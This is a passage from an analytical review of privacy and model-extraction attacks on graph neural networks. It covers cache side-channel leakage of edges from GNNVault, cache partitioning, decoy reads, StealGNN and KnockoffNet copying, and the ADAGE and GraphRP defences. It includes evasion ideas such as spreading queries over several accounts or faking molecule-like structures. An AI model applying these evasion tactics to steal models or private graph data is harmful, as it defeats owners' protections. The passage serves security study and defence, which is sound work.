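| Citeseer | 65.2 | 60.3 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| Pubmed | 77.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Computers | 75.5 | 56.6 | 77.6 | 77.4 |
| Photo | 83.7 | 68.3 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| CoraFull | 59.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 55.8 |

GNNVault's parallel design lowers accuracy by less than 2%, as the paper claims for GNNVault as a whole, but the cascaded design lowers it by up to 3.7 points. On Citeseer, Computers and Photo, both designs are more accurate than the ordinary GCN, perhaps because the similarity edges add useful information. Someone who stole everything outside the enclave would get only the backbone, which is about 9 to 21 points less accurate than the parallel design.

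Ding and colleagues tested link stealing on the numbers that pass from the backbone to the rectifier, and report that these leak no private edges. This is expected, since the backbone never uses the real graph. They didn't test attacks that monitor memory accesses, and their threat model explicitly excludes side-channel attacks on the enclave.

Outside the enclave, GNNVault should work well against a cache attacker, who would see only reads that follow the substitute graph. Ding and colleagues assume that node features are public, so the attacker could build that graph anyway. Inside the enclave, the rectifier must still combine values from each node's real neighbours. SGX encrypts the enclave's data in main memory, but the enclave uses the processor's ordinary caches, so the pattern of reads could still reveal the edges.

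The attack might be harder there than on the M1's GPU, because the rectifier in the model used for Cora reads fewer than 200 numbers per node instead of 1,433 features. That would leave smaller footprints that are harder to tell apart. But the attacker would be watching an Intel CPU, and the M1 results don't show how well that would work.

### Dividing the cache or fixing the reads

Cache partitioning gives each program its own part of the cache. The victim's reads then can't evict the attacker's lines, so Prime+Probe has no evictions to measure.

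Dividing the M1's system-level cache (SLC) between the CPU and the GPU probably wouldn't be enough. An attacker who primes from the GPU would have lines in the GPU's part, where the victim could still evict them. The division would have to separate one program from another, even when both use the GPU. It would also leave each program with less cache, 4 MB if two programs shared the SLC equally. Xu and colleagues call for chip designers to rethink shared caches, but don't propose a specific design or measure the overhead of one.

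The owner of a GNN can't redesign the chip but can change the software so that its reads don't depend on the private edges. The simplest way is to read every node's features for every query. Cora's features take up about 127,000 cache lines, nearly twice what the SLC can hold, so reading them all should push out all the attacker's lines. But the model would read almost 700 times as many feature lists as in an average query on Cora, and about 380 times as many on Computers. Running time could increase by less than these ratios, because one long regular read is more efficient than many scattered ones, or by more, because the long read also displaces other useful data from the cache.

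If the graph seldom changes, the owner can make one such pass, store all the labels and answer queries from the stored list. An attacker who queried a node would then see only the lookup of that node, which they already knew about. This may take less computation than any other way of stopping the attack as Xu and colleagues describe it. It wouldn't suit a service that constantly has to classify new nodes, and a program on the same machine might still learn which nodes other customers look up.

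Decoy reads would take less work than a full pass but are easy to get wrong. If the software picked new decoys for every query, the attacker would remove them by averaging over thousands of runs. If each node kept the same decoys, they would survive the averaging, but the attacker could remove most of them by checking each edge from both ends. To prevent this, the owner would have to choose decoys in pairs, so that if u is a decoy for v, v is also a decoy for u. With as many paired decoys as real neighbours, at most half of the edges an attacker reported would be real, and the model would read twice as many feature lists.

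### Why harmless noise doesn't stop copying

GRID can't stop StealGNN because it guarantees that no label changes. The most likely class stays the same for every node, so the attacker receives the same hard labels, trains on the same examples and gets the same surrogate. This is true of any noise that preserves labels, however much it changes the probabilities.

Protecting the stored graph doesn't help either, because StealGNN's attacker supplies the graph. GNNVault does better here because its customers can only choose nodes from the stored graph. But its node features are public, so an attacker could request every node's label and train a copy of the model on the features and labels, as in the earlier attack that combined real features with invented edges.

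To disrupt a hard-label attack, a service has to return wrong labels or refuse to answer. Unless it can tell attackers from customers, customers will also get wrong labels or refusals.

One defence is to monitor an account's queries over time. ADAGE (2025) tracks how diverse the queries are across sessions and blocks requests that look like an extraction attempt. This description comes from *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026), which proposes a rival method. The paper criticises ADAGE for having to store query histories and for leaving the model exposed until it has collected enough queries. It doesn't compare the two methods or report any test of ADAGE on data-free queries.

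The delay before the monitor triggers could matter against StealGNN, because even 50 invented graphs would give an attacker 12,500 labels. Such unusual traffic might trigger the monitor sooner, but an attacker might spread the queries over several accounts.

### Giving wrong answers to unfamiliar graphs

Wen and colleagues' own method, GraphRP, judges each query separately. It is designed for graph classification, where each query is a whole graph. It summarises the graph's structure using the nodes' neighbour counts, how often their neighbours are linked to each other, and the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the edges. It then measures the distance d from this summary to the nearest of several typical summaries of the training graphs, and computes

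α = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(d − τ)))

Here τ is the distance at which a graph begins to look suspicious, and γ sets how sharply α changes from near 0 for familiar graphs to near 1 for unfamiliar ones. Each layer of the model adds α times a learned disturbance to its output. In this method, called model reprogramming, Wen and colleagues train the disturbance to change the answers to unfamiliar graphs while leaving the original weights unchanged.

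GraphRP was tested against KnockoffNet, an attack that queries the victim with graphs from other sources. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and with the defence, for an attacker who receives hard labels. GraphSAGE was usually the weakest of the three types of surrogate tested.

| Dataset | Victim | GraphSAGE copy | Best of three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 94.5 → 93.2 | 73.5 → 57.2 | 88.4 → 75.3 |
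| ENZYMES | 66.3 → 64.7 | 48.7 → 34.2 | 65.6 → 54.5 |
| NCI1 | 84.5 → 81.6 | 60.7 → 50.2 | 78.2 → 65.5 |
| PROTEINS | 80.1 → 78.9 | 69.5 → 50.0 | 71.6 → 63.3 |

NCI1 has two classes of nearly equal size, so the GraphSAGE copy of that model was no better than guessing. An attacker who chose a better surrogate would still get a partly useful copy. The paper says that GraphRP reduces accuracy by less than 2%, but its results show a drop of 3 points on NCI1. The defence also made the model about 8% slower.

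Wen and colleagues mention StealGNN but didn't test GraphRP against it. Their closest test uses a generator that produces graphs with the same structural statistics as the real data. With this generator, the hard-label copy of the MUTAG model reached 58.8%, only slightly better than the 57.2% from the ordinary attack. The attack isn't strictly data-free, because the generator needs those statistics. The results are also inconsistent, since an appendix table shows this attack doing worse than the ordinary one and appears to have swapped the hard-label and soft-label figures.

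GraphRP might catch StealGNN's simplest queries, since a graph with only self-loops looks nothing like a molecule. But its test for suspicious graphs checks only their structure, so an attacker who put invented features on a plausible structure, such as a few joined rings, might pass as a customer. Wen and colleagues argue that attackers can't imitate the training graphs without having seen them, but the general shape of a molecule is widely known.

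The paper also proves a lower bound on how much worse the copy must be than the victim. The bound is a term for the damage done by the disturbance, minus 2M times the distance between the attacker's queries and normal ones. M is the largest possible loss, and the distance runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The bound guarantees nothing when the queries look nothing like normal ones, because the subtracted term is then 2M, which is more than the damage term can ever be. It also guarantees little when the queries look normal, because α is then close to 0 and the disturbance does hardly any damage. The experiments are therefore better evidence for GraphRP than the theorem, but they cover only graph classification. Wen and colleagues leave node classification, the main task in the StealGNN experiments, to future work.
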